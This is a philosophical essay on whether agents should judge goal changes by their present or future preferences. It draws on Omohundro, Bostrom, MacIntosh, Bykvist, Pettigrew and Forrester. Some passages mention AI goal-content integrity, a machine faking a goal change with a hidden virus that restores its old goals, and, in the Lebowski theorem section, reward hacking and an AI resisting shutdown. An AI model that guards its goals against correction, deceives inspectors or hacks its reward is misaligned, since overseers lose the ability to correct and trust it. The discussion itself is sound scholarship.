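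Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, supplied the best-known illustration, which LessWrong's *Preference stability* retells. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows this and refuses, because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he now regards those deaths as bad. The later Gandhi's satisfaction with the murders would not be a reason to take the pill. The page applies the same logic to a paperclip maximiser, provided that it understands how its code affects the world. A less capable agent might want to keep its goals but fail because it can't tell which improvements would preserve them.

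Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the tendency "goal-content integrity" and included it among the few aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. His argument covers only final goals, which correspond to fundamental preferences. An intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns. He also considers goal preservation more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself or switch bodies has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. Survival seems more basic to us, he suggests, because most people also value their own survival for its own sake.

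### From prediction to advice

Omohundro and Bostrom are mostly predicting what capable agents will do. Bostrom explicitly uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and sets aside whether an agent with that skill is rational in some fuller sense. The prediction is a good one for any agent that already plans by its present goals, as the theorem on realistic agents confirms. But a person who wonders whether to plan that way needs a further argument.

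The best argument for this view starts from the fact that people decide at particular times. The novelist can be moved only by what she cares about when she chooses. Her present numbers already include any concern for how her later self will feel. Beyond that, it is hard to see how learning that she would later rate everything 9 could give her a reason to do anything, since those ratings would reflect standards she doesn't share. She also never has to compare numbers from two different utility functions, as the hedonistic agent does.

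A maxim popular among writers on the subject also supports this view. According to LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, decision theory can help you win but doesn't specify what counts as winning. If you are mistaken about what you want, or want inconsistent things, you have something to correct. Otherwise, rationality alone gives you no reason to replace your wants with ones that are easier to satisfy.

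This maxim is slightly weaker than the present-goal rule. It protects your wants from outside interference, but it doesn't specify whether those are the wants you have today or the ones you will have when the results arrive. Someone who thinks the later wants matter too can therefore accept the maxim without contradiction.

The pill case is also weaker support for this view than it appears. Almost everyone thinks Gandhi should refuse, but that might be only because almost everyone thinks murder is wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses a similar pill to support a different idea, that a drug can change what you think is right without changing what is right. To separate the two explanations, we can reverse the case and offer a contented killer a pill that would make him a pacifist. Under the present-goal rule he should refuse for the same reason as Gandhi, but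 few readers will be as sure that he should.

A defender of the rule can accept this result. The rule concerns which choice fits an agent's aims, even when those aims are terrible, as the killer's are. The rest of us still have excellent reasons, given our own present goals, to slip him the pill. This position seems consistent, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that the rule explains what is admirable about Gandhi's refusal.

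### When present goals favour their own replacement

An agent that follows the rule keeps a goal because it expects the goal to fare better that way, but sometimes changing the goal serves it better. Bostrom and Omohundro both mention an agent that is short of memory and deletes a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. Omohundro also imagines an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by changing the stored function, though Omohundro says nobody is likely to want to build one. People have a more ordinary reason to change their goals, because they work harder at what they love than at what they merely need. A medical student who wants to cure patients may do well to become fascinated by anatomy for its own sake.

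The most important exceptions arise when others respond to what an agent wants. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) analyses an example from nuclear deterrence. A leader wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. A hostile power will attack her country unless it expects her to retaliate, and it can tell what she would really do. Once an attack has happened, retaliation can only add to the harm, since nobody will be left to deter. She would therefore hold back, and the hostile power attacks because it knows this.

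In MacIntosh's figures, an attack followed by retaliation causes 100 harms, 50 of them from the retaliation, so the attack alone must cause the other 50. If the leader comes to prefer retaliation, the chance of an attack falls to 0.01.

| | Chance of attack | Harm if the attack comes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present preferences | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Come to prefer retaliation | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

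Her present preference for the least harm implies that she should acquire a preference for retaliating. MacIntosh calculates a utility of 97.9 for acquiring the preference (his figures actually come to 98) and 50 for refraining from retaliation. Those totals start from different baselines, so expected harm gives a cleaner comparison, but it leads to the same conclusion. The conclusion also holds for less lopsided odds. If the chance of attack is *p* without the change and *q* with it, the expected harms are 50*p* and 100*q*, so the change is worthwhile whenever it more than halves the chance of attack.

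### A new utility function or a clever policy?

MacIntosh argues that the leader cannot deter an attack just by adopting a policy of retaliation while her underlying goals stay the same. If she wanted retaliation only as a means of preventing harm, she would stop wanting it once the enemy attacked, because it could no longer prevent any. The enemy would foresee this and attack, so to deter them she has to want retaliation for its own sake.

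MacIntosh's argument depends on separating the reason for acquiring a preference from the object of that preference. The leader acquires hers to prevent harm, but she then wants retaliation for its own sake. In the formula for expected utility, U itself has changed.

The philosopher David Gauthier had offered a different solution. On his account, the leader keeps her preference for the least harm but adopts a disposition to retaliate, and an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. Retaliating would then be rational even though it went against her preferences. Some of his critics replied that a rational agent could neither do this nor sincerely intend to. MacIntosh's version avoids this dispute because the leader never acts against what she wants. She chooses well by her old preferences before the attack and by her new ones after it.

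After an attack, her new preference for retaliation can only do harm, but she has no motive to drop it because she no longer ranks the least harm first for that period. MacIntosh adds a refinement for the case in which she learns that the attack was coming whatever she preferred. A plain preference for retaliation would then commit her to killing people to no purpose. Judged by her old goal, she does better to acquire a narrower preference, for retaliating only against attackers whom the prospect of retaliation could have deterred. This deters just as well and risks less harm.

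MacIntosh is less convincing about how anyone would change their preferences. He claims that a rational agent who sees the advantage of having a preference will come to have it, much as someone who sees good evidence comes to believe. But evidence bears on whether a belief is true, whereas the usefulness of wanting revenge doesn't make revenge look more attractive. He grants that believing something for money would be irrational, but replies that no comparable standard applies to wants. Even if he is right, most people can't want things on demand. He allows that the leader might have to arrange some conditioning instead, which seems more realistic for humans. A program that can edit its own utility function wouldn't have this difficulty.

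An agent may get better results, by its present utility function, if it behaves as though it had a different one. Miller and colleagues ask why it would then change the function and not just the behaviour. They answer that changing the function can be part of the best behaviour. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything you value unless you change what you value, and will know if you only pretend. Such cases usually arise only where the agent cares how others will treat it, so a machine far more powerful than anything around it would seldom have a reason to change its function.

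Promises work the same way as threats. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants Alice to be nice to it and offers her a reward. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by giving the reward, so Alice doesn't expect one and is mean. If the machine visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, Alice can believe the promise, and the machine does better by its old utility function, even after giving the reward. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the machine's concern for its reputation might have the same effect. But being able to self-modify makes reputation less reliable, because a machine that has publicly cheated can regain trust by publicly rewriting itself, and so has less to lose by cheating.

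Another bargain appears in a comment on a LessWrong post by erratio. Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they traded values, as they would like to, Alex would want to paint and Beth would want to compose, and the world would have more of what each originally wanted. But if they could make a binding contract to work for each other, they could get much the same result and keep their values. As with Alice, changing values is worthwhile because ordinary promises are unreliable.

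An agent judging by its present goals would often do even better by faking the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine might also change sincerely but hide a virus near its code that later restores the old function. Other agents will anticipate such tricks and demand evidence that is hard to forge. Whether the agent's present goals favour a real change therefore depends partly on whether others can inspect its mind, because faking works only if they can't.

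Once an agent actually changes its goals, it also judges later changes by the new goals, which may lead to outcomes it would never have approved under the old ones. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. Each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products, because it expects this to produce more of its original product. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace will bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, even though it judged each change by the goal it had at the time.

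An agent that changes its utility function could protect its original goal by making the new function strongly averse to any later change that would be a loss by the original one. But its partners have less reason to trust it if it keeps an easy way back to its old goals. An agent that needs others' trust may therefore have to give up some of this protection, and then judging each change by its present goals does not guarantee that its original goal will be protected.

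### Was growing up a mistake?

The most familiar complaint about the rule is that it is far too conservative. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, gives the argument. A desire for something tends to make you bring it about, so if you lose the desire, that thing becomes less likely. Losing almost any desire is therefore bad when judged by the desires you have now. The same was true when you were five, so by this standard you should never have given up the desires you had then.

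The objection needs two qualifications. First, the rule is neutral about changing desires that have no effect on whether they come true. A football supporter watching at home could stop caring who wins without changing any result. Second, the rule applies only to choices, and nobody chooses to outgrow most childhood wishes. But the objection survives if we imagine a pill that would make a child's fundamental preferences permanent. A well-informed six-year-old who follows the present-goal rule would seem to have good reason to take it.

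Part of the answer is that much of growing up doesn't involve fundamental preferences. A girl wants to be an astronaut because she pictures adventure and floating about, and she loses interest when she hears about the years of training. She has learned something about the means. She also stops liking very sweet things and starts liking olives, but like the man choosing between sorbet and chocolate, she wanted pleasant tastes all along. The pill would leave both changes alone, so she loses nothing by having them.

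This reply covers much of childhood, but it leaves out most of what people would be sorriest to have missed. The girl will come to love particular people she has not met, to care about strangers, and to want a life no longer centred on her parents. These are not better ways to get what she wanted at six, and by her ranking at six some of them are losses, because they will take her away from the people and things she loves most. Unless she also wants to grow up, which is a preference about her preferences, the rule gives her a reason to take the pill.

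Bostrom discusses an adult version, in which a person decides to have a child without particularly valuing the future child or even liking children, and predicts that this will change. He suggests that such people may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which they can't get unless their goals change. They are then like the novelist who values calm at 6, accepting a new goal to get something they already want. This seems right for some parents, but it doesn't cover someone who became a parent by accident, hadn't wanted to, and is now glad.

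He also remarks that people may let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. This is probably the defender's best practical reply. Someone who is unsure what she fundamentally wants has a reason, by her present goals, not to fix her first guess permanently, because later experience may prove it wrong. Many apparent changes in values may be discoveries of this sort. But the reply fails for someone who knows, as the novelist does, that she would be changing her values rather than discovering them.

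*The Desire Machine* rejects a looser rule that would allow any change that makes a person's desires more coherent. It argues that an adult's desires are too different from a five-year-old's to count as a more coherent version of them. It also argues that coherence is too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set. The second objection is hard to answer, particularly when the question is whether to let one's ambitions fade.

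The defender can reply that the rule never requires anyone to regret past changes to her goals. An adult who judges growing up by her present goals does not see it as a mistake, and she is not sorry that she lost the goals she had at six. MacIntosh makes the same point about the leader, who has no reason to regret her decision because she now judges it by a retaliator's values.

Future changes are more troublesome. A woman of forty who follows the rule should see anything that would change her fundamental preferences by the age of seventy as a threat to what she cares about, and should prevent it if she can do so without giving up much. But she remembers being just as attached to other things at ten and at twenty-five, and she is glad that nobody offered her the pill then. If she takes this as a reason to leave her future alone, even where she has nothing to learn about what she wants now,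 she is giving weight to the satisfaction of a future self whose goals she doesn't yet share.

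## The view that satisfaction after the change is what counts

Under the later-satisfaction rule, you judge an option by how well its results satisfy the utility function you will have when they occur. The woman of forty could follow this rule by setting aside her present goals and choosing what would give her a life she will want at seventy. Most growing up passes this test. The girl will come to love people she has not met yet and will be glad to have them, and under this rule what she wanted at six no longer matters.

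By this rule, the novelist should go on the retreat, which scores 9, rather than stay at work, which scores 6. She should go even if the retreat made it certain that she would never finish her novel, because afterwards she wouldn't mind.

### The person who lives with the result

One argument for the rule is that the later self has to live with the consequences. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so his present enthusiasm is a poor reason to pay. Pettigrew's brother made the opposite mistake when he let his dislike of broccoli stop him from learning to enjoy it.

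These cases are persuasive, but the present-goal rule gives the same answers. To explain why, Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a diner who is about to order a huge meal and wants dessert after it, although by then she will be too full to want any. If she wants dessert only on condition that she will still want it when it comes, she doesn't now prefer a future in which she is served dessert she doesn't want. Most desires for food and thrills are conditional in this way, so an agent who judges by her present goals will also take her later tastes into account. Ideals are not conditional in this way. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. The two rules can conflict only over unconditional desires like this one.

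Bricker also describes a case in which they do conflict. A would-be philosopher has one job offer, in rural Wyoming, and will otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He now ranks country life near the bottom, and would still do so as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon come to prefer country life, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a driver. Bricker concludes that moving is the more prudent choice, meaning the better one for his life as a whole. The driver's low opinion of Wyoming is irrelevant because the driver never has to live there.

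How convincing this is depends on why the philosopher doesn't want to go to Wyoming. If he expects to be bored there, he is wrong about the future, and he should go under both rules. If he thinks a life without symphonies is a lesser life however much he enjoys it, his later contentment doesn't refute his objection. Even so, by staying he would accept a life he likes less because of his opinion of one he would have liked more, and it is reasonable to ask who would benefit from that.

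### Comparing the lives one might lead

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Her future preferences can't settle whether she should marry, because whichever life she chooses, she will prefer the other. Bykvist instead judges each life by how she would feel about it while leading it.

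The 2007 paper develops this answer with numbers. A positive number means that the person favours a life, so that she tends to be glad of it and to see it in a good light. A negative number means that she disfavours it, and zero means that she is indifferent. In one of his cases, a woman's attitudes to two possible lives depend on which of them she leads:

| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
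|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer life 1 whichever life she led, so it seems natural that life 1 is better for her. But it also seems natural that a life is good for someone if and only if she favours it while leading it. By that principle, life 2 is good for her and life 1 is not, so life 1 can't be better for her. The two principles contradict each other, so we have to give one up.

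Bykvist keeps the second. He compares only the numbers on the diagonal, where each possible self rates the life she leads. Life 2 scores higher, 6 to 0, even though the woman leading it would wish she had life 1. He denies that this neglects her regret, because the 6 measures her attitude to her whole life, including the regret, and deducting more for it would count it twice.

The principle he gives up has another defect when there are three lives. Suppose a man would rank them 3, 1, 2 if he led life 1; 1, 2, 3 if he led life 2; and 2, 3, 1 if he led life 3. In each pair, he would prefer the same life whichever of the two he led: life 1 to life 2, life 2 to life 3, and life 3 to life 1. The principle therefore ranks the lives in a circle, and he can't choose the best one.

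Bykvist also considers judging both lives by the preferences the person will actually end up with. In his example, a philosopher choosing between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. By this standard, whichever life he chooses is the better one, so he would have to know his choice before he could work out which to choose. The diagonal comparison avoids this problem because it compares how much he would favour the Oxford life as a professor with how much he would favour the Swedish life as a fiddler, and the result is the same whichever he chooses.

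This account compares finished lives well, but it supports the later-satisfaction rule less directly than it seems to. To keep the model simple, Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout any one life. The model therefore contains no earlier self whose goals the choice would override, whereas the novelist has one. Bricker includes earlier selves by averaging a person's ratings over a whole life, which gives the novelist's present ambition some weight.

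Both philosophers are also asking what is good for a person, and Bricker expressly leaves open whether pursuing that good is rational. A father offered a fortune in exchange for his family's ruin might agree that he would be better off taking the money and a pill that stops him minding. He can still refuse, because he cares about more than his own well-being.

### Wanting the same thing all along

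Another defence of the rule is that it overrides nobody's values, because values never really change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave an economic version of this idea. Besides the heroin addict, they discuss people who hear a lot of good music and come to want more of it, which the economist Alfred Marshall had attributed to a change of taste. In their model, people want music appreciation, which they produce from hours of listening and skill. Listening adds to the skill, so later hours yield more appreciation. People then choose more of it, just as they would buy more of a good whose price had fallen.

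Learning to like something then means giving up some enjoyment now for more later. As an invented example, suppose that an hour of string quartets gives 1 unit of enjoyment to a beginner and 3 to anyone who has already listened for a hundred hours, while an hour of television always gives 2. A beginner who chooses quartets over television loses 100 units over the first hundred hours, regains them over the next hundred, and gains 1 unit per hour after that. She can calculate this with one unchanging utility function, and Pettigrew's brother could do the same for broccoli.

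Stigler and Becker, who assume that tastes are fixed, conclude that an addict who correctly foresaw all the harm heroin would do him and took it anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped him. Someone who thinks that heroin changes what the addict fundamentally wants can doubt this, because he may no longer want what he wanted when he chose to take it.

Pettigrew calls the general form of this idea the "unchanging utility solution". It scores each moment of a life by what the person endorses at that moment and adds up the scores. A week with sorbet on Monday and chocolate on Friday scores higher than a week with the reverse order. Pettigrew finds this "admirably democratic", since each self judges its own moment. He accepts the results for ice cream, broccoli and Erik's theme park, but he has two objections to using the method for everything.

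One objection is that the method puts too much emphasis on satisfaction in the moment. Chinara has been planning a novel for years. She would love to have written one, though she doesn't much value the writing itself. Other novelists have told her that this strong wish disappears once the book is finished. She will therefore never have the book while she still wants it, so the method advises her not to start. Pettigrew thinks that she could rationally write it anyway, and it is hard to disagree. People often work for things they will not live to see. A father who cares about his daughter's health after his death is an extreme case, because by then he will have no utility function for the result to satisfy.

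A defender could let each self rate the whole life, including the parts still to come. Chinara's high rating of a life that contains the novel would then count for each day she spends writing. Pettigrew does not object to this proposal, which is close to his own view. But it counts what she wanted years before the book appeared, so it is no longer a version of the later-satisfaction rule.

Pettigrew's other objection is that the method makes it too easy to justify a change of values. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation, expects police work to suit her later values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones (say, 7.1 against 7). Under this method, she must join the police. She would have to do so even if the job were going to reverse every one of her values, because the method ignores the size of the change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to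 value something if you would drop it for any new value that promised slightly more satisfaction.

A supporter of the rule can point out that Aneri will value other things just as sincerely after she changes, and that she may be overrating what she happens to care about this year. This is a fair reason not to be complacent about one's present values, but it doesn't show that they should count for nothing.

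### Wanting whatever happens

A job might still frustrate Aneri's new values. Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (*Analysis*, 2024) takes the rule to its limit. Suppose you could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Whichever desire you acquired, you would then favour having it, so the two are tied. Woodworking seems to break the tie because it is much easier to arrange. If desires are better when they are easier to satisfy, the best desires are those already satisfied.

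Forrester imagines a machine that uses minor neurosurgery to make you want everything that happens. The world is the same as before, but you now approve of all of it, including its injustices, and nothing frustrates you. You also lose any motive to change things and become lethargic, although whether contentment has this effect on real people is an empirical question.

Philosophers have long given similar advice. The Stoic Epictetus told his students to wish for events to happen as they do, rather than demand that events follow their wishes. For Bricker, "Make your preferences conform to the world!" is one half of prudence, and the other half is to make the world conform to your preferences. But the Stoics also held that wealth, reputation and the other things that fortune can take away are not really good, so a Stoic who stops wanting them believes he is correcting an error. Under the later-satisfaction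 rule, the only reason to come to want whatever happens is that you will then have what you want.

The desire machine changes its user's desires to fit the real world. It is a counterpart to the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 and which simulates any experience its user likes. Most people think that plugging into the experience machine would not be good for them, which is a problem for hedonism, the theory that only pleasure makes a life go well.

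Many philosophers who reject hedonism think that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. This theory seems to give the right answer about Nozick's machine, since someone who wants to write a novel and only seems to be writing one does not have what she wants. But it gives the wrong answer about the desire machine, whose users have everything they want. Hedonism recommends both machines, because the users of both enjoy themselves.

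In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions whether desire theories avoid even Nozick's original objection. The objection is certainly stronger if desires can be changed, because a person could first make herself want only simulated experiences and then plug into the machine with all her desires satisfied.

Forrester's solution is to say that a satisfied desire benefits you only to the extent that its object is worth wanting, a condition the later-satisfaction rule cannot supply. Bricker had tried to do without that condition. In 1980 he considered a "complacency pill" that makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with life, whatever happens. His method appears to recommend the pill for the same reason it recommends Wyoming. He replies that he would doubt whether the ever-complacent person was still him. He holds that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is as bad as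 death, so the pill would end his life rather than improve it.

This reply depends on the break being sharp. Someone who took a thousandth of a pill every day for three years might change no faster than people do when they settle into a new career, yet end up as complacent as someone who took the whole pill at once. Bricker allows that personal identity may come in degrees, so he could count a gradual change as a partial loss. But the move to Wyoming would then be a partial loss too, and he would have to say how much satisfaction makes up for it.

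Bricker imagines another pill, which makes its taker the willing slave of a wicked master and also makes him prefer whatever life he actually leads to any other. The slave ranks his own life first but is still miserable. Bricker counts taking this pill as the least prudent choice, because the man would have had a life of positive utility without it. The utility numbers therefore need to measure how satisfied a person is with his life as well as how he ranks it against the alternatives.

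That is difficult to establish for someone who is equally satisfied with everything. Bykvist suggests defining favouring in terms of preference. You are indifferent towards something if you don't mind whether it happens, and you favour something if you prefer it to a thing you are indifferent towards. By this definition, a person who rates all outcomes alike is indifferent to everything and favours nothing, so her life scores 0. If favouring is a matter of preference, the novelist's 9 after the retreat is really a 0, and under the later-satisfaction rule she should stay at work for the 6.

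A defender can keep the 9 only by treating favouring as more than preference, such as a feeling of gladness. That feeling might well be worth having, but the novelist would then be going on the retreat to get it, and an agent who follows the present-goal rule could do that too if she wanted the feeling enough.

### The Lebowski theorem

If changing itself is such an easy way for a machine to be satisfied, a sufficiently clever machine might do nothing else. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made a joke of this in a tweet, which Jason Kottke quoted in his April 2018 blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. According to Bach's "theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is "harder than hacking its reward function". Bach was answering the fear that a machine told to make paperclips would turn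 the whole Earth into them. He thought it would find a way to stop caring about paperclips and take it easy. Kottke's post also cites an earlier version of the idea in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether it is easier to do the job or to get out of it.

The theorem applies to an agent that scores the future by the reward it will then receive, but not to one that scores it by its present goal for the outside world. The hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues are of the first kind, and their best policy is to install a utility function that is always at its maximum. Omohundro's chess machine is of the second kind. It has the goal of winning as many games as possible and keeps a running count of its wins in memory. Like the realistic chess player, it judges by its present goal, so it leaves the count alone and even protects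 it from tampering.

*The Lebowski Theorem*, an online post that sets out both sides of the argument, suggests on Bach's behalf that a machine has no reason to care about "real" wins if its designers reward it according to the count. This is a sensible point about which goal training will produce, since a machine rewarded for a number may well end up wanting the number. A machine that wants a high count will hack the count because that achieves its goal. But a machine that wants to win at chess won't, and intelligence alone won't make it want a high count instead.

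Human behaviour is evidence against the theorem in its general form. A commenter on the post points out that many people pursue goals far harder than obtaining large amounts of drugs.

Even a machine that seeks reward might not be as harmless as Bach's idler. Difficulty would deter it only if effort reduced its reward. Another commenter points out that an AI which hacked its reward would be switched off within days and lose all later reward. To prevent the shutdown, it might take on very hard tasks.

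### Satisfying people by changing what they want

The rule is more disturbing when one person applies it to another. Preference utilitarians hold that the right action produces the most preference satisfaction overall. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that this doesn't specify how to produce the satisfaction. If Ben is starving, we can give him food or try to make him want to die. The philosopher John Rawls complained that if satisfaction is all that matters, we must be ready to give up any attachment or loyalty whenever doing so promises more of it.

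Zinke thinks that changing people's preferences is sometimes right. In one example, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might reasonably get her interested in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains while her partner wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. A friend who persuaded one of them to prefer the other's choice would be helping them both.

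But the same reasoning supports using a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case, including the day of the week on which the last dinosaur died. A preference utilitarian who approves of this method would have a duty to plug in everybody. Most people strongly prefer that nobody tamper with their preferences, but Zinke answers that the machine can remove that preference first, so that the rest of the procedure frustrates no preference.

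In a smaller example, Derek Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and promises you a lifetime's supply. You would satisfy a very strong desire every day, but it is hard to believe that your life would be better. Bykvist's distinction between favouring and merely preferring explains part of this. Someone who wants not to have a headache usually dislikes headaches and is neutral about being without one, so giving her that want and then satisfying it would add nothing good to her life. If the addict only dreads going without the drug, his daily dose also just brings him from bad to neutral. But this explanation doesn't cover a drug, or a machine, that makes people positively delighted with what they get.

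Zinke considers a restriction on which we satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Ben then gets his food, Ann takes up painting, and nobody has to plug into the machine. But a preference utilitarian can't justify this restriction, because she cares only about total satisfaction, and the machine produces more of it. The obvious justification is that people should determine their own preferences, which treats autonomy as valuable in addition to satisfaction.

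The restriction also applies regardless of why a preference is impossible to satisfy. People often stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. The best-known discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A girl who grows up in a town whose schools don't admit girls may lose any wish to study and be content with the life she has. By the later-satisfaction rule, she has no complaint if she is as satisfied as she would have been with an education. An official who followed the rule on her behalf would have no reason to build a school for girls if discouraging her were cheaper and left her just as satisfied.

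Zinke, citing Elster and Luc Bovens, mentions a proposal to separate deliberate adaptation from the unconscious kind. The fox fools himself without noticing, whereas Ann might recognise that she can't sing and set out to love something else. This distinction seems to capture part of what is wrong in the girl's case, since she never decided to stop wanting an education. But someone who has read about the desire machine and chooses to enter it is also adapting deliberately.

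## Appeals to higher-order preferences and to objective value

The novelist can judge the retreat by the ambition it would remove, as the present-goal rule requires, or by the contentment it would produce, as the later-satisfaction rule requires. Each rule uses one of the two competing utility functions to choose between them, so a supporter of the other function can complain of bias. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a standard that comes from neither function. The novelist might ask which function she would prefer to have, or which is closer to the truth about what is worth caring about.

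### Wanting to want

Most people dislike some of their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) mentions people with racist or sexist instincts who wish they didn't have them. Such a wish is a second-order preference, because it is about another preference. First-order preferences are about anything else, such as flavours or careers.

Harry Frankfurt made the idea of higher-order preferences prominent in 1971 with the example of a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. In 1974 Richard Jeffrey expressed the idea in decision theory by letting an agent rank her own possible preference rankings.

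*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji 2025) gives a formal treatment. Ji's agent likes a preference if she values the act of choosing as though she held it. For example, she may value willingly giving up cake for salad more than willingly giving up salad for cake. If her attitudes satisfy Ji's axioms, they can be represented by an ideal ranking of outcomes and a rule that picks an option from each menu as the benchmark for her choice. This captures how people feel about their choices, but people may also care about desires they don't act on. An addict who abstains every day may still wish that he didn't want the drug.

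Pettigrew describes a man called Giang, who values seriousness in everything from novels to conversation. He could join in when his friends joke, and might enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. He also wishes he valued seriousness a little less. His friend Gail has the balance he would like, and if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually match hers.

An agent who follows what Pettigrew calls the "utility of utility" solution assigns utilities to the utility functions she might have, and defers to these second-order utilities when her first-order ones might change. Under this rule, Giang should see more of Gail. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose *Big Decisions* (2006) is about choices that transform the person who makes them, proposed something close to it.

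Under the present-goal rule, Giang's wish can also count, since he has it now, but only as one preference among others. Suppose that evenings of jokes would lower Giang's first-order utility by 5, and that becoming more like Gail is worth 3 to him. By the present-goal rule he should stay at home, but by the utility of utility rule he should go out, because under that rule his second-order preference has authority over his first-order ones.

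Only some second-order preferences could have this authority. MacIntosh's leader wants to prefer retaliation, but only because having that preference will prevent harm, so her wish depends on the goal it would replace. Giang's wish to be less serious, by contrast, is not a means of getting more time for serious things.

Pettigrew mentions two ways to apply the rule, and in the novelist's case they can give different answers. The first is to bring about the utility function she would most like to have. If she wishes she didn't care about the book, she should go on the retreat. The second is to score each option by every function she might have, weighting each function by how much she would like to have it. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.8 to the indifferent function, which rates everything 9, and 0.2 to her present one. Staying scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4, and the retreat scores 0.2 ×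 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, so she should stay. The indifferent function adds the same amount to both options whatever its weight, so only her present function can make one score higher than the other.

The simpler version seems closer to what she wants. If she longs to be free of an ambition, it would be odd to advise her to keep it on the grounds that a person without it would have no preference either way. But we can't use even this version to advise her until we know whether she does long to be free of it, since many ambitious people are glad to be ambitious.

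### When the higher preferences change too

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy. Before the child, he preferred not to have a boring parent's preferences. Afterwards he had those preferences and apparently approved of having them. His second-order preferences had changed along with his first-order ones, so they can't settle whether he chose well unless we first decide whether the earlier or the later ones count.

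The economist David George defended the use of second-order preferences against this worry in 2001. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), he argued that most preference changes affect only first-order preferences, so a person's second-order preferences can serve as a fixed standard for her welfare. He thought we can still assess her welfare when her second-order preferences change, as long as they don't change together with her first-order ones.

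This covers the addict who hates his craving before, during and after his addiction. It is less likely to cover parenthood or a long retreat, because people who take up a new way of life usually learn to admire it. If the novelist comes home with no interest in her book and no wish to regain it, she is in the same position as the boring father.

She might then consult her third-order preferences, which concern her second-order ones. Pettigrew gives a believable example in which a man prefers reality television to Handel, wishes he preferred Handel, and hates himself for the snobbery of that wish. But third-order preferences can change too, and hardly anyone has preferences at the fourth or fifth level. Always appealing to the next level up will therefore either go on forever or reach a level where the agent has no preferences.

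Frankfurt thought a person could end the regress of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to a desire, so that no question about higher levels remained. Gary Watson objected that this is arbitrary, because a second-order desire is just another desire. It only adds to the conflict unless something else explains why it represents the person's own position. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account had been "terribly obscure" and had not shown why stopping there wasn't arbitrary.

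Watson's objection applies even if nothing changes over time. When a person's first- and second-order preferences conflict, she can resolve the conflict by changing either. Pettigrew compares her to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C and disbelieves that it is below 30°C. That person has to give up one of these attitudes, but logic doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise become more frivolous or stop reproaching himself for being serious.

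Sometimes the second-order preference is clearly the one to drop. A gay man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality may wish he were attracted to women. If he later accepts himself, he gives up the wish and keeps the attraction, and few people today would think he resolved the conflict wrongly. The addict's wish is wiser than this man's because heroin is bad for the addict and love isn't bad for the gay man. That explanation appeals to what is worth wanting and doesn't depend on the level of either preference.

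### Coherence among desires

One might try to avoid choosing between levels by requiring only that all of a person's desires fit together. *The Desire Machine* lists several standards of this kind. You shouldn't desire both a thing and its opposite, or something you know to be impossible. If you desire each of two things, you should desire to have both. You should desire the means to your ends, and you shouldn't have a desire that you desire not to have. *The Desire Machine* considers the proposal that a change of desire is rational if and only if it brings you closer to satisfying these standards as a whole.

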